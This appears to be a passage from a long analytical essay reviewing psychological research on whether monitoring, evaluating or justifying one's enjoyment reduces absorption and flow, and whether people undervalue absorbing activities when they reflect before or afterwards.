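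In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster made the stronger claim that some states are "essentially by-products", meaning that people can reach them only through actions with some other aim, because trying to produce them prevents them. One of his examples is the insomniac who keeps herself awake by trying hard to fall asleep, and another is spontaneity. Elster also discusses indirect techniques, which make it harder to say which states belong on his list, since an insomniac can bring on sleep by taking a pill.

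Absorption seems to fit Sidgwick's description better than Elster's, since the amateur violinist plans her evenings in order to become absorbed and often succeeds.

### Listening to Stravinsky

In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) separately varied whether people tried to be happy and whether they monitored their happiness. They played four groups Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which they chose because its discords make it hard to know how one feels about it. One group only listened. Another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third continually moved a slider to show how happy they felt, and a fourth did both. Before and after the music, everyone rated their happiness and mood, and adjusted a drawing of a face between a frown and a smile.

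Monitoring lowered happiness on both the rating scale and the drawn face. Trying to be happy mainly lowered people's ratings of their mood. Schooler and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their draft of the chapter doesn't give the number of listeners.

They also point out that monitoring may have made the reports more accurate without worsening the experience. Someone who hadn't tracked her feelings might have assumed afterwards that she felt better because she had just heard some music, while someone using the slider would know that she had been uneasy for most of the piece. The researchers reply that, in either case, people who monitored themselves ended up believing they were less happy. That is true, but if the monitoring only corrected a mistake, it didn't reduce anyone's enjoyment.

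Using a slider also takes attention away from a difficult piece of music, because the listener has to decide how far to move it and remember to keep doing so. Testing whether this distraction explains the result would have required another group that used the slider to rate something else, such as the loudness of the orchestra.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether rating a feeling spoils it. In 1974, Gerald Cupchik and Howard Leventhal found that people thought cartoons less funny when they scrutinised their own amusement. But in 2005, Iris Mauss and colleagues had one group turn a dial throughout a funny film to show how amused they were, while another group just watched. The groups did not differ significantly in their later reports of amusement, their facial expressions or their bodily responses. This result is consistent with Genc and colleagues' foot-pedal experiment.

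The difference may come from how hard the question is. Someone laughing at a film knows that she is amused, so she can report it on a dial without much thought. Someone listening to *The Rite of Spring* has to work out what she feels, and may stop following the music while she does. This explanation would fit most of these results, but it fits the cartoon results less well, since people usually know whether a cartoon is funny.

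### New Year's Eve, 1999

Schooler and colleagues also surveyed 475 people about New Year's Eve 1999. In the last week of December, people reported their plans for the evening, how much they expected to enjoy it, and how much time and money they expected to spend. Over the next two months, they reported how it had gone.

Eighty-three per cent enjoyed it less than they had expected, and the average shortfall across everyone was 1.62 points on a 10-point scale. The average shortfall was 2.43 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small one, and 0.9 for those who hadn't planned to celebrate.

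These numbers measure disappointment, not enjoyment, so they don't show that people who try harder to have fun have less of it. A guest who expects a 10 and gets an 8 counts as more disappointed than one who expects a 5 and gets a 5, though the first guest had the better night.

The researchers' own statistical model shows how much this matters. Among people who expected to spend the same time and money, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with a shortfall 0.82 points larger. Assuming that this figure is in points on the scale, and leaving out the terms for time and money:

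actual − expected = constant − 0.82 × expected

Adding expected enjoyment to both sides gives:

actual = constant + 0.18 × expected

People who looked forward to the evening more enjoyed it slightly more, but not by as much as they had predicted.

The result about preparation still holds after this correction. Among people with equal expectations, those who planned to spend longer getting ready were more disappointed, which means they also enjoyed the evening less. But there are ordinary explanations for this. For example, a host who has cooked for twenty people may be tired before anyone arrives and spend the party serving drinks. The researchers suspected that people with high hopes kept checking whether the evening was living up to them, but they didn't ask anyone about this.

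### Wanting happiness and judging it

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, asked whether valuing happiness too much makes people less happy. They gave 59 women a questionnaire with statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". Among women under relatively little stress, those who agreed more strongly were less satisfied and more depressed. Among women under a lot of stress, valuing happiness made no difference.

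One of the seven statements was "I would like to be happier than I generally am". Unhappy people have good reason to agree with that, so the questionnaire partly measured unhappiness.

The second study avoids this problem because it was an experiment. Seventy women read a passage about how either happiness or making accurate judgments benefits health, friendship and success. They then watched a two-minute film. Some saw a popular figure skater win a gold medal, and others saw a happy couple's night out, followed by the wife's sudden death.

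Women who had read about happiness felt less positive about the skater's victory than those who had read about judgment. They also liked some abstract shapes less, which psychologists treat as an indirect sign of a worse mood. The two groups did not differ in these ways after the sad film. Women who read about happiness and watched the skater were also more disappointed in their own feelings (3.1 against 1.7 on a nine-point scale). This disappointment statistically accounted for the less positive feelings they reported.

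The experiment also bears on the pursuit of enjoyment. Women who had read about happiness tried harder to feel good during both films, but they felt worse than the others only during the happy one. Mauss and colleagues infer that trying isn't harmful in itself. They think people feel worse when they are disappointed at being less happy than they believe they should be. On this view, the women weren't disappointed during the sad film because it gave them a reason not to feel happy.

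This is a sensible reading, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 35 women saw the skater. They reported their disappointment after the film, along with their other feelings, so they could have enjoyed it less for some other reason and been disappointed as a result. Trying to feel happy might also interfere with joy but not affect sadness, which would produce the same pattern.

Thirteen years later, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, tried to separate valuing happiness from judging one's own happiness. They dropped the statement about wanting to be happier and added two new ones, producing two short scales. The first, "aspiring to happiness", measures how much people treat happiness as an important goal. The second, "concern about happiness", measures their tendency to judge how happy they are, with statements such as "If I don't feel happy, I worry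 about it".

The research involved 1,815 people in five groups, but the comparisons with well-being used only three groups (772 people). The table gives the average correlations with a combined measure of life satisfaction, psychological well-being and freedom from depression. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship.

| | Well-being at the time | Well-being six months later |
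|---|---|---|
| Concern about happiness | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Aspiring to happiness | −0.05 | −0.10 |

One of the groups, 159 women, also kept a diary for eight days. Each evening they recalled the best thing that had happened that day and said how they felt about their reaction to it. Those more concerned about happiness were more often disappointed or otherwise unhappy with how they had felt. Women who were more often unhappy with their reactions tended to have lower well-being six months later, even after the researchers accounted for how good the events had been.

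It seems that people can want very much to be happy without suffering for it, provided they don't keep judging that they fall short. But the research was correlational, and someone who agrees that she gets distressed when she isn't happy is already reporting something about her well-being. Unhappy people also have more reason to worry about their happiness. Zerwas and colleagues checked whether a general tendency to worry could explain their results, and 16 of the 20 links between concern and well-being in the questionnaires remained significant. They didn't test whether concern predicted a change in well-being over the six months. Such a link would have been better evidence that concern does harm.

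Evidence for the original finding about valuing happiness is mixed. A 2021 replication, *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, supports it. In *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, those who valued happiness more had more negative feelings, but there was no significant link with the other two measures of well-being. Zerwas and colleagues also cite research in which people in Russia and East Asia who valued happiness more were better off, apparently because they saw happiness as something to share with others.

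The 2021 replication also found that "prioritizing positivity" is a good way of pursuing happiness. People who do this aim at happiness when they make their plans, arranging their days around things they expect to enjoy. This is evidence against a broad reading of Mill, but not against Sidgwick, who warned only against keeping pleasure as one's main conscious aim during an activity.

### Counting shapes, steps and pages

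Jordan Etkin, a marketing researcher at Duke University, found in 2016 that monitoring one's output rather than one's feelings, as people do when they count their steps, can also reduce enjoyment. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes her six experiments.

In the first study, 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Some were told how many they had finished. They coloured more shapes than the others, but less creatively, and enjoyed it less. In another study, 95 students went about their day with a pedometer. Some checked their steps regularly, while others had the display taped over and believed they were testing whether the device was comfortable. Those who could see their steps walked further and enjoyed walking less. They had chosen to wear the pedometer, as had all but four of the people offered one.

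Telling people to check regularly might have turned the walk into a chore, so Etkin repeated the experiment with 100 people and let some of them check only if they wanted to. Seventy-one per cent of that group later said they had checked regularly. As before, people who could see their steps enjoyed walking less, said it felt more like work, and were less happy at the end of the day.

Etkin argues that counting draws attention to output, so something people did for fun starts to feel like a job. She tested this with 310 people who read for eight minutes, some of whom could see how many pages they had read. Seeing the page count made reading less enjoyable for people who were told beforehand that it would be fun and for people who were told nothing. It made no difference to those who were told the reading would be useful and educational, perhaps because they already thought of it as work.

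In a later experiment, people who had counted their pages read less when they were given two extra minutes to read without counting. In another, people who could see their progress were less willing to keep reading afterwards. These results are useful because they cover what people did as well as what they said. Even if the page counters were accurately reporting a dull experience, that wouldn't explain why they found it duller than everyone else did and stopped sooner.

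Tracking a activity with numbers doesn't always reduce enjoyment. Jin, Halvari and colleagues (2020), in *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, suspected that Etkin's tasks were too easy for people to learn anything good about themselves from a running score. They had 226 people solve mathematics problems for seven minutes. Half could see a running count of their attempts and correct answers, and everyone learned whether each answer was right. On a seven-point scale, seeing the count raised women's enjoyment from 4.2 to 5.1. It lowered men's from 4.8 to 4.3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

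Jin and colleagues think the women had underestimated themselves and were pleased to see how well they were doing. The women had predicted lower scores for themselves than the men had, but they did just as well. In another experiment, with word puzzles, the researchers first told some people that they had done better than 90 per cent of participants. Women who heard this got no extra enjoyment from seeing their score, presumably because they already thought they were good at the puzzles.

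The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks because it relies on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. The key result for enjoyment in the word puzzles would not have reached the usual threshold under a standard two-tailed test. The mathematics result is still clear enough to show that keeping count doesn't always spoil enjoyment. This is unsurprising, since immediate feedback is supposed to help bring on flow.

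People can also judge their leisure against other ways they might have spent the time. Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021), in *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, found that people who thought of leisure as a waste of time enjoyed it less, especially when they did the activity purely for its own sake. After Halloween, such people said they had enjoyed parties less, but the belief mattered less for taking children trick-or-treating, which they could see as part of being a parent. The researchers also led some people to think of leisure as wasteful, and those people then enjoyed a funny video less. Participants didn't have to count anything or track their feelings; suspecting that an activity needed justification was apparently enough to reduce their enjoyment. This is a particular problem for play, which has no purpose beyond itself to justify it.

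### Savouring and mindfulness

Research on savouring, which means deliberately attending to a pleasant experience in order to prolong or deepen it, suggests that attending to one's own enjoyment doesn't always reduce it. In a 2012 study by Paul Jose, Bee Lim and Fred Bryant, 101 people recorded their pleasant events, how they responded to them, and their mood for 30 days. They were happier on days when they savoured more, and savouring partly explained why good events made them happy. But people may also savour more when they are already in a good mood, and the diaries don't show which came first.

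Bryant's questionnaire on savouring covers activities as different as becoming absorbed in the moment, concentrating on a taste or sound, and congratulating oneself. Someone who closes her eyes to concentrate on a peach is attending to the peach rather than to her own enjoyment. Only some kinds of savouring involve stepping back to notice that one is having a good time, so we can infer little about self-monitoring from the general benefits of savouring.

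Mindfulness is a better test because people who practise it observe their own feelings. In 2006 Ruth Baer and colleagues developed a questionnaire that separates several parts of mindfulness, including noticing one's experience and not judging it. People who judged their thoughts and feelings less had fewer psychological symptoms. Noticing was related to fewer symptoms only among people with experience of meditation, so it may have done them little good before they learned to meditate. This fits the view of Zerwas and colleagues that people can compare how they feel with how they want to feel without getting upset about the result.

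Meditators may also become better at knowing what they feel. In a 2007 study by Jocelyn Sze and others, people trained in Vipassana, a form of meditation involving close attention to the body, watched emotional films. Their reports of how they felt matched changes in their heart rate more closely than did the reports of dancers or people with neither kind of training. If trained attention makes reports more accurate, monitoring can be useful even when it slightly reduces enjoyment.

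Neither finding shows that people can be mindful and deeply absorbed at once, and in Sheldon and colleagues' studies, more mindful people reported less absorption. A meditator on a park bench might be content without being absorbed in anything. Mindfulness is therefore a good counterexample to Mill's claim that people who ask whether they are happy stop being so, but not to the claim that self-observation competes with flow.

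Studies of people who track their happiness over weeks don't support Mill either. *Raise of Happiness Following Raised Awareness of How Happy One Feels* (Bakker, Burger and colleagues, 2020) followed repeat users of a Dutch website where people record their happiness and compare it with others'. On average these users became somewhat happier. But they had chosen to keep using the site, and some probably first visited it during a bad period that would have passed anyway. They also made most of their records after the events, so they were mainly judging their days in retrospect rather than monitoring their experience as it happened.

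*Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* reviews research on teaching people to be happier. It lists several common doubts, including the fear that pursuing happiness defeats itself, and says researchers have discarded most of them. Such training may work partly by changing what people do all week, so it could succeed even if checking one's feelings during a concert is a bad idea.

### Evaluation, comparison and divided attention

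A listener who asks during a slow movement whether she is enjoying herself takes some attention off the music. She may also compare her feelings with what she had hoped for, and she may be disappointed by the answer. Any of these could reduce her enjoyment, but there is stronger experimental evidence for some than for others.

Negative evaluation is the best supported of the three. Zerwas and colleagues found the link with lower well-being in every group they tested, and Mauss and colleagues produced the disappointment in an experiment. Research on mindfulness also supports it. But most of this evidence is correlational and the experiment was small, so it is reasonable to think that judging one's feelings harshly does harm, but not to be confident about how much.

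Comparison with a standard is harder to isolate, because nobody can be disappointed without some idea of how things should have gone. The women who enjoyed their mathematics more when they could see their score presumably compared it with what they had expected of themselves and liked the result. In the New Year's Eve survey, people with higher expectations had a slightly better time, so the survey can't show that high standards reduce enjoyment. Comparison probably matters mainly because it so often ends in an unfavourable judgment.

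Counting pages made reading less enjoyable because of what it made people think about, rather than because it divided their attention. In one of her reading experiments, Etkin tested the effect of divided attention by having some people remember an eight-digit number while they read. They read less than people with nothing to remember, but enjoyed it as much. Listening to tones didn't spoil the golfers' putting either, so a second demand on attention isn't enough to spoil an activity.

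However, reading for eight minutes doesn't take up most people's full attention. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert's *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010) suggests that attention matters more in daily life. They used a phone app to question 2,250 adults at random moments, and found that people's minds wandered almost half the time. People were less happy when their minds wandered to neutral or unpleasant subjects than when they focused on what they were doing, and no happier when their minds wandered to pleasant ones. Mind-wandering also predicted later unhappiness, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

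Etkin's result is even weaker evidence about activities that require a person's full attention. To find out whether divided attention causes the harm in them, researchers would have to study people doing such activities that they already love, and ask some to report on their enjoyment and others to report equally often on something else.

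## How people value absorbing activities before and after them

The case against value targets built from self-assessment requires that people undervalue absorption, flow and play when they judge them beforehand or afterwards. For example, a painter who never stops to ask whether she is enjoying herself while she paints can still undervalue painting on Friday, when she decides to spend Saturday clearing out the garage.

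Nobody can directly measure how much people should value an afternoon of painting, so psychologists have compared what people say about an activity before, during and after it, and compared what they say with what they do. When these conflict, at least one is probably misleading, but the conflict alone doesn't show which.

### Enjoyment before, during and after

In 2015 Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach of the University of Chicago published six experiments on how much people care about enjoying what they do. *Our shifting motivations* (Fradera, 2015) describes one in which 102 people rated jokes for five cents each. Half said before they started how much it mattered that the jokes were funny, and half said so partway through. Those already reading jokes thought it mattered more.

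The pattern was similar outside the laboratory. Gym-goers cared more about enjoying a workout while they were at the gym than they did a week later. During a visit, science museum visitors cared more about feeling their horizons broaden than they did when they looked back on it or ahead to the next one. But the results they hoped for, such as better health, mattered to them about equally during the activity and outside it.

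These ratings show that people's priorities change, but not that the view they hold before or after the activity is the mistaken one. People in the middle of a workout might care too much about enjoyment, just as hungry shoppers care too much about snacks.

In another experiment, with 401 people, some judged jokes or extracts from a computer manual for 5 or 10 cents each, and others only predicted how long they would keep going. The predictors expected to last longer for more money but thought it wouldn't matter whether the material was fun. Their average estimate was 24 items out of 30. The people who did the task stopped after about 13 manual extracts or 20 jokes, and the pay made no difference.

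Fishbach concludes, in Chicago Booth's *To lose weight, have fun*, that people overestimate how long they can stick to something boring. The people making the predictions had nothing to lose by exaggerating their stamina, but that wouldn't explain why they ignored the difference between a joke and a computer manual.

In the last experiment, most people given a free choice took a dull task over a fun one that paid less. The researchers steered other people towards one task or the other, and those who did the dull one regretted it more. People seem to have undervalued fun beforehand and realized this soon afterwards. If they were like the gym-goers, they may have forgotten it a week later.

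Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, studied plans that last for months. When they asked people why they would set a New Year's resolution, 90 per cent said because it was important in the long run, and only 10 per cent because it was enjoyable. They also followed 2,000 Americans who had made resolutions, though only 577 completed all four surveys over the year. People who got more enjoyment from pursuing their resolution said at the next survey that they had stuck to it better. How important they thought the resolution was did not significantly predict how well they said they had stuck to it.

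The results were similar for 267 people in China a month after they made their resolutions, and for 439 people in the United States who wanted to walk more and reported their step counts. Most people don't seem to expect this. Asked three times whether enjoyment or importance would better predict sticking to a healthy diet, people chose enjoyment 1.3 times on average, slightly less than the 1.5 expected by chance.

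That is a mild bias, and New Year's resolutions probably make it look stronger than it is. People rarely need a resolution to do something they already enjoy, so the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of how they plan a holiday. Also, knowing what will keep you going is different from knowing what is worth doing. Someone could wrongly expect to stick to a dull diet and still be right that her health matters more than enjoying her meals.

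These experiments give fairly good evidence that people planning an activity think too little about how much they will enjoy it. But reading jokes for five cents each is very different from flow, and nobody in these experiments had to choose between an absorbing activity and a merely pleasant one.

### The paradox of work

In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) followed 78 workers for a week with experience sampling and found that they seemed to undervalue flow. The great majority of their flow came at work, yet they wished more often at work than in leisure that they were doing something else. Psychologists call this the paradox of work.

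Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people judge what they want by social convention and overlook how they feel. People are expected to want to escape from work, so an engineer absorbed in a design problem might say she would rather be at home. They also thought that people organise their free time badly and so get little flow from it.

Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, are reluctant to accept that convention explains people's answers about their wishes, because if those answers are unreliable, people's other answers may be too. They also object that the 1989 study inferred flow from high challenge and skill, a method that favours work. Someone who likes her job may still say she would rather be on a date.

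Engeser and Baumann signalled 100 employees in various jobs seven times a day for a week and asked about all the components of flow and about mood. The table gives the averages from almost 4,500 reports, on scales from 1 to 7. "Tension" covers feeling stressed, annoyed, nervous or worried.

| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure, such as sport or seeing friends | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
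| Creative leisure only, such as painting or gardening | 5.72 | 5.68 | 2.25 |
| Passive leisure, such as television or resting | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Chores and other obligations | 4.71 | 4.97 | 2.91 |

People had slightly more flow at work than in active leisure, and much more than in passive leisure, so the 1989 result wasn't just an artefact of the measure. But they were happier and less tense in their free time, and Engeser and Baumann think this is why people at work wish they were elsewhere. An office worker who wishes she were painting might gain flow as well as happiness and calm, since people reported more flow during creative activities than at work. If she wishes she were watching television, she would give up flow for calm, which isn't obviously a mistake.

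They also found that people felt more was at stake at work than in active leisure, and that this accounted for the difference in flow between the two. Higher stakes went with more flow but less happiness. Some of the flow at work may therefore come with a fear of getting things wrong, and people could reasonably want the flow without the fear.

Engeser and Baumann inferred their explanation from average moods and didn't test whether the people who most wanted to be elsewhere were also the most tense. But their explanation is more plausible than the explanation that appeals to convention, because it doesn't require people to be mistaken about what they want.

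The paradox of work is weak evidence about how people value their work when they look back on it. The workers in 1989 said what they wanted at the moment a signal interrupted them, often at their desks. An accountant might long to go home every afternoon in March and still say in retirement that she had loved the work.

### Long afternoons and short memories

People judge an activity afterward from memory, which may lead them to undervalue long stretches of absorption. Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and thinking about it*, distinguish the "experiencing self", the person as she lives each moment, from the "remembering self", the same person when she looks back and says how a holiday was. If a moment lasts about three seconds, she lives through some 20,000 of them in a waking day and forgets nearly all of them.

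In experiments on emotional films, painful medical procedures and loud noises, people later judged an episode mostly by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern called the peak/end rule. The episode's length made little difference, which psychologists call duration neglect.

In one trial of an experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the two, they tended to choose the longer trial, which involved more pain overall but ended less badly.

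If u(t) is how good an experience is at time t, the two ways of scoring an episode are roughly:

total value = the sum of u(t) over the whole episode

remembered value = a weighted average of u at the peak and u at the end

Suppose a man spends one hour on a jigsaw puzzle on Monday and four hours on Tuesday. On both evenings his enjoyment averages 6 out of 10, peaks at 8 and ends at 6. If the peak and the end count equally in memory, he remembers each evening as a 7, although his total enjoyment, measured as the average multiplied by the hours, was 6 on Monday and 24 on Tuesday. He would remember a two-minute fairground ride that peaks and ends at 9 as better than either evening.

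This is the best reason to think that people undervalue absorption when they look back, because many absorbing activities are long and steady, with few memorable moments. Undervaluing it also affects what they do next. Kahneman and Riis cite a study of holidays in which the enjoyment people recalled predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip, while the enjoyment they reported at the time did not.

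But under the peak/end rule, people can also overrate flow. A climber whose best moment comes at the end, when she reaches the top at sunset, may forget two cold hours on a ledge. A bad ending can have the opposite effect. Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens raptly to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. He says the noise ruined the experience, although he had already enjoyed half an hour of music. The rule therefore predicts that people undervalue long episodes compared with short ones, not that they undervalue absorption itself.

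Applying the rule to flow is also guesswork, since the experiments used short and mostly unpleasant episodes. The total is the right answer only if every moment has equal weight and the order of good and bad moments doesn't matter. The second violinist might think an evening was better because the quartet finally got through the fugue at the end, even if she has forgotten nothing about the rest. Kahneman once treated such evaluations as merely flawed measures of experienced happiness, but he and Riis hold that they matter in their own right, partly because people care about the story of their lives.

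Kahneman and Riis suggest measuring the quality of experience by asking people whether they want the present moment to continue or end. They say this works for flow as well as for pleasure. By that measure, much of the flow that Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre found at work might score badly, because people wished they were doing something else. Kahneman and Riis concede that the answer also depends on what the person expects to happen next. So even reports made during an activity aren't a neutral measure of what absorption is worth.

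### Having to give reasons

People may also misjudge an activity because they have to explain why they like it. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams, some after writing down why they liked or disliked each one. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports a correlation of 0.55 between expert tasters' ratings and those of students who gave no reasons, but only 0.11 for students who gave reasons. However, most of the students who gave reasons had to taste all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have mixed up the jams. Disagreeing with an expert about jam also doesn't necessarily make a student wrong about what she likes.

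Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted that last objection, so they tested choices by how satisfied people were later. Forty-three women looked at two posters of famous paintings and three humorous ones, then chose one to take home. Ninety-five per cent of those who hadn't given reasons chose a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. About 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others. Wilson and colleagues think people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a funny caption, and later return to their original tastes.

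Both experiments were small, and neither appears in FORRT's *Studies published in the 1990s*, a list from a database of replications. The related claim that people choose better when something distracts them from a decision has held up poorly in testing. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 people that found no advantage from distraction. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* notes that psychologists still disagree about how well people know the reasons for their choices.

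If the poster result is real, someone who has to justify her hobbies might understate their value, because it is easier to explain that running lowers blood pressure than to say what was good about an afternoon spent absorbed in a model railway. But the problem would be the demand for reasons, not reflection in general. Wilson and colleagues themselves relied on reflection when they asked the women, weeks later, how much they liked their posters.

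### Knowing better and watching television

When researchers ask people which activities make them happy, the answers favour demanding ones. Jarrett (2017), in *We know what will make us happy, why do we watch TV*, describes two surveys by L. Parker Schiffer and Tomi-Ann Roberts. Nearly 300 people rated how enjoyable, effortful and daunting they found dozens of activities, and said how often they did each one. Some activities were passive, like watching films, and others were more likely to produce flow, like making art. Participants also picked the activities they thought did most and least for lasting happiness.

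Participants associated effortful activities with lasting happiness but spent much more time on passive ones. They did an activity less often if they found it daunting, though effort itself didn't seem to put them off. They tended to see the flow-producing activities as both daunting and less enjoyable.

*Skills make you happy* (Alberhasky and Raghunathan, 2023) reports a similar gap. In five experiments, people were happier doing activities that improve with practice than doing unskilled ones such as surfing the web. Greater flow statistically accounted for the difference. People correctly recognised that the skilled activities would make them happier, but they may still spend most of their leisure time on unskilled ones.

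These people rated flow-producing activities highly but failed to do them, which is the most direct evidence against the idea that reflective people undervalue flow. A value target based on what they think is good for them would include more piano playing than one based on what they do on a typical weeknight. For demanding flow activities, reflection therefore seems to correct a bias in people's choices.

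However, convention could influence these answers too, since most people know that making art sounds better than watching television. Schiffer and Roberts also asked about lasting happiness, and people could believe that meditation has lasting benefits without valuing the hours they spend doing it.

The people surveyed may also have made a narrower mistake by underestimating how enjoyable demanding activities are. They rated these activities as less enjoyable, but the employees in Engeser and Baumann's study were happiest when they were doing sport or something creative, and less happy when watching television. Perhaps people remember the trouble of getting the paints out and forget how much they enjoy painting. However, the employees who were painting when the signal came were people who like to paint, so someone who expects to hate painting may still be right.

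Choosing television isn't always a mistake. Passive leisure was among the least tense parts of the employees' week, and a nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may need rest more than flow. Alberhasky and Raghunathan also found that relative experts got more happiness from skilled activities than amateurs did. A beginner who watches television instead of practicing the violin may not miss much enjoyment, because playing may not be much fun for another two years.

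### Regretting the work

In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2006) studied how people feel long after choosing work over pleasure. "Hyperopia", the medical word for long-sightedness, is their term for being too prudent. They expected guilt about indulgence to fade with time and the feeling of having missed out to last or grow.

In their most relevant study, 63 people at an airport and in a city park recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some recalled a choice from the previous week and others one from at least five years before. The researchers asked some people to recall choosing work and others to recall choosing pleasure. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

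| What the person chose | Feeling | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Work | Missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Pleasure | Regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Pleasure | Guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |

They found the same pattern when 69 students looked back on a winter break. Students who thought about the break that had ended a week earlier mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more. Those who thought about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more. Twenty-four alumni at their 40-year reunion had even stronger regrets about too much self-control.

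These results suggest that people looking back over many years don't neglect pleasure, and that people looking back on last week may judge their fun too harshly because they still feel guilty. But the regret experiment had only about 16 people in each group, and they chose which occasions to recall. Someone recalling a choice from five or more years ago is likely to remember missing a friend's wedding for a deadline, rather than skipping the pub on an ordinary Thursday. That alone could make old decisions to work look worse.

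FORRT lists one replication, with mixed results, of a 1994 paper by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, which reported that people's regrets shift over time from things they did to things they left undone. Keinan and Kivetz argue that their own effect is different from this shift, so the mixed replication doesn't count directly against them, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on small studies of regret.

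People looking back after many years could also overvalue fun. The alumni already had their degrees and could take for granted whatever their winter studying had done for them. A student who would have failed chemistry if she had gone skiing has more reason to be glad she studied instead, even if forty years later she remembers only that she missed the trip.

More importantly, Keinan and Kivetz asked about pleasure in general, including parties, travel and, in other experiments, chocolate cake, but not about absorption. The work that people regretted might have been the more absorbing option, since people tend to report more flow at work than at leisure. A programmer who missed a summer of beach parties to write a game may have given up a lot of fun but gained a lot of flow. If she regrets it at sixty, she values fun more in hindsight, and might value flow less.

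### How anyone knows that flow is good

Much of the evidence that flow is worth more than reflective people say comes from reflective people themselves. The climbers and chess players whom Csikszentmihalyi interviewed were looking back, and so was he when he explained where the theory came from. Almost sixty years after the event, Csikszentmihalyi (2004), in *Flow*, recalls playing chess at the age of ten, near the end of the Second World War. He says that he forgot the world crumbling around him and that "for hours I had a great time".

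Surveys of how often people experience flow also rely on memory. Csikszentmihalyi reports that roughly one in five Americans say they get this involved in something several times a day, and about 15 per cent say they never do.

If people could not judge the value of flow by reflecting on it, their testimony about it would be worthless, and there would be much less reason to think that flow is good. If Csikszentmihalyi is right that people in flow are too involved to be happy until it is over, much of the pleasure comes from reflecting on it afterward.

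A defender of the argument could cite reports made during the activity. In Engeser and Baumann's data, people were somewhat happier than usual when they were more deeply in flow, with a correlation of 0.31. These are still self-reports, but they don't depend on long memory or on a considered view of one's life. They give modest support to the value of flow. Engeser and Baumann also looked for the happiness that is supposed to follow flow, and found that flow at work didn't predict greater happiness at the next report. But the reports were about two hours apart, so a brief rise in happiness could easily have faded by then.

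Behaviour is another source of evidence. We can see that a climber goes back every weekend without interviewing her. But people also go back to the television every evening, for far more hours, so anyone who uses the climber's choices to defend the value of absorption has to explain why the viewer's choices count for less.

The best reply to the objection from self-report is that people can recognise a good and still give it too little weight. A man may truthfully call sailing the best thing in his life and go only twice a year. The people who describe flow most warmly are also unusual, since researchers sought out devoted climbers and chess players. Csikszentmihalyi could not have heard about milder experiences that people had forgotten, such as a pleasant afternoon sorting buttons. Self-reports therefore show that reflection does not miss flow altogether, but not whether it misses some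 of the quieter kinds.

### When people judge, and what they judge

Whether reflection leads people to undervalue these goods depends on when they make the judgment and on whether they are judging demanding flow or idle fun.

People are most likely to undervalue absorbing activities when they are planning. They seem to give too little weight to whether they will enjoy themselves, especially when a duller option offers money or some other result. This should affect idle fun most, because it offers little besides enjoyment. People can justify an hour of violin practice as self-improvement, but not an hour of Twister. They also know in advance that demanding activities are good for them, though they may underestimate how much they would enjoy them.

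Soon after an activity, people can often tell that a dull task was a poor choice or that a rehearsal was wonderful. But they may judge a lazy weekend harshly because they feel guilty about it. If the peak/end rule applies to absorption, they will also undervalue long, even stretches of it, whether or not the activity is demanding. That would be a problem for anyone who asks people to rate whole days from memory, but researchers have not yet tested this prediction on flow.

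Many years later, people seem more likely to overvalue idle fun than to undervalue it, but there is little evidence about how they judge demanding flow. A retired surgeon may remember her career with pride because of the patients she saved, and hardly think about how absorbing it was to operate. To find out how people value the absorption itself, researchers would have to record how absorbed people are over many years and later ask them which of those years they would live again.

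## When absorption is good and when it is not

The argument against value targets built from self-assessment assumes that absorption, flow and play are good in themselves, since people can undervalue them only if they are good. This is easy to accept about an evening of Haydn but much harder to accept about a night at a slot machine, because some people lose themselves in things that ruin them.

### What makes an absorbed hour good

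Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, hedonists think it consists only of pleasure, while desire theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons other than pleasure or desire.

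For hedonists, absorption is valuable only because people enjoy it or because it lets them enjoy something else. A reader who keeps checking whether she likes her novel gets less pleasure from it, but on the hedonist view she would lose nothing if she could get the same pleasure while distracted. So hedonists should reject the claim that absorption is good in itself, even if they recommend a great deal of it.

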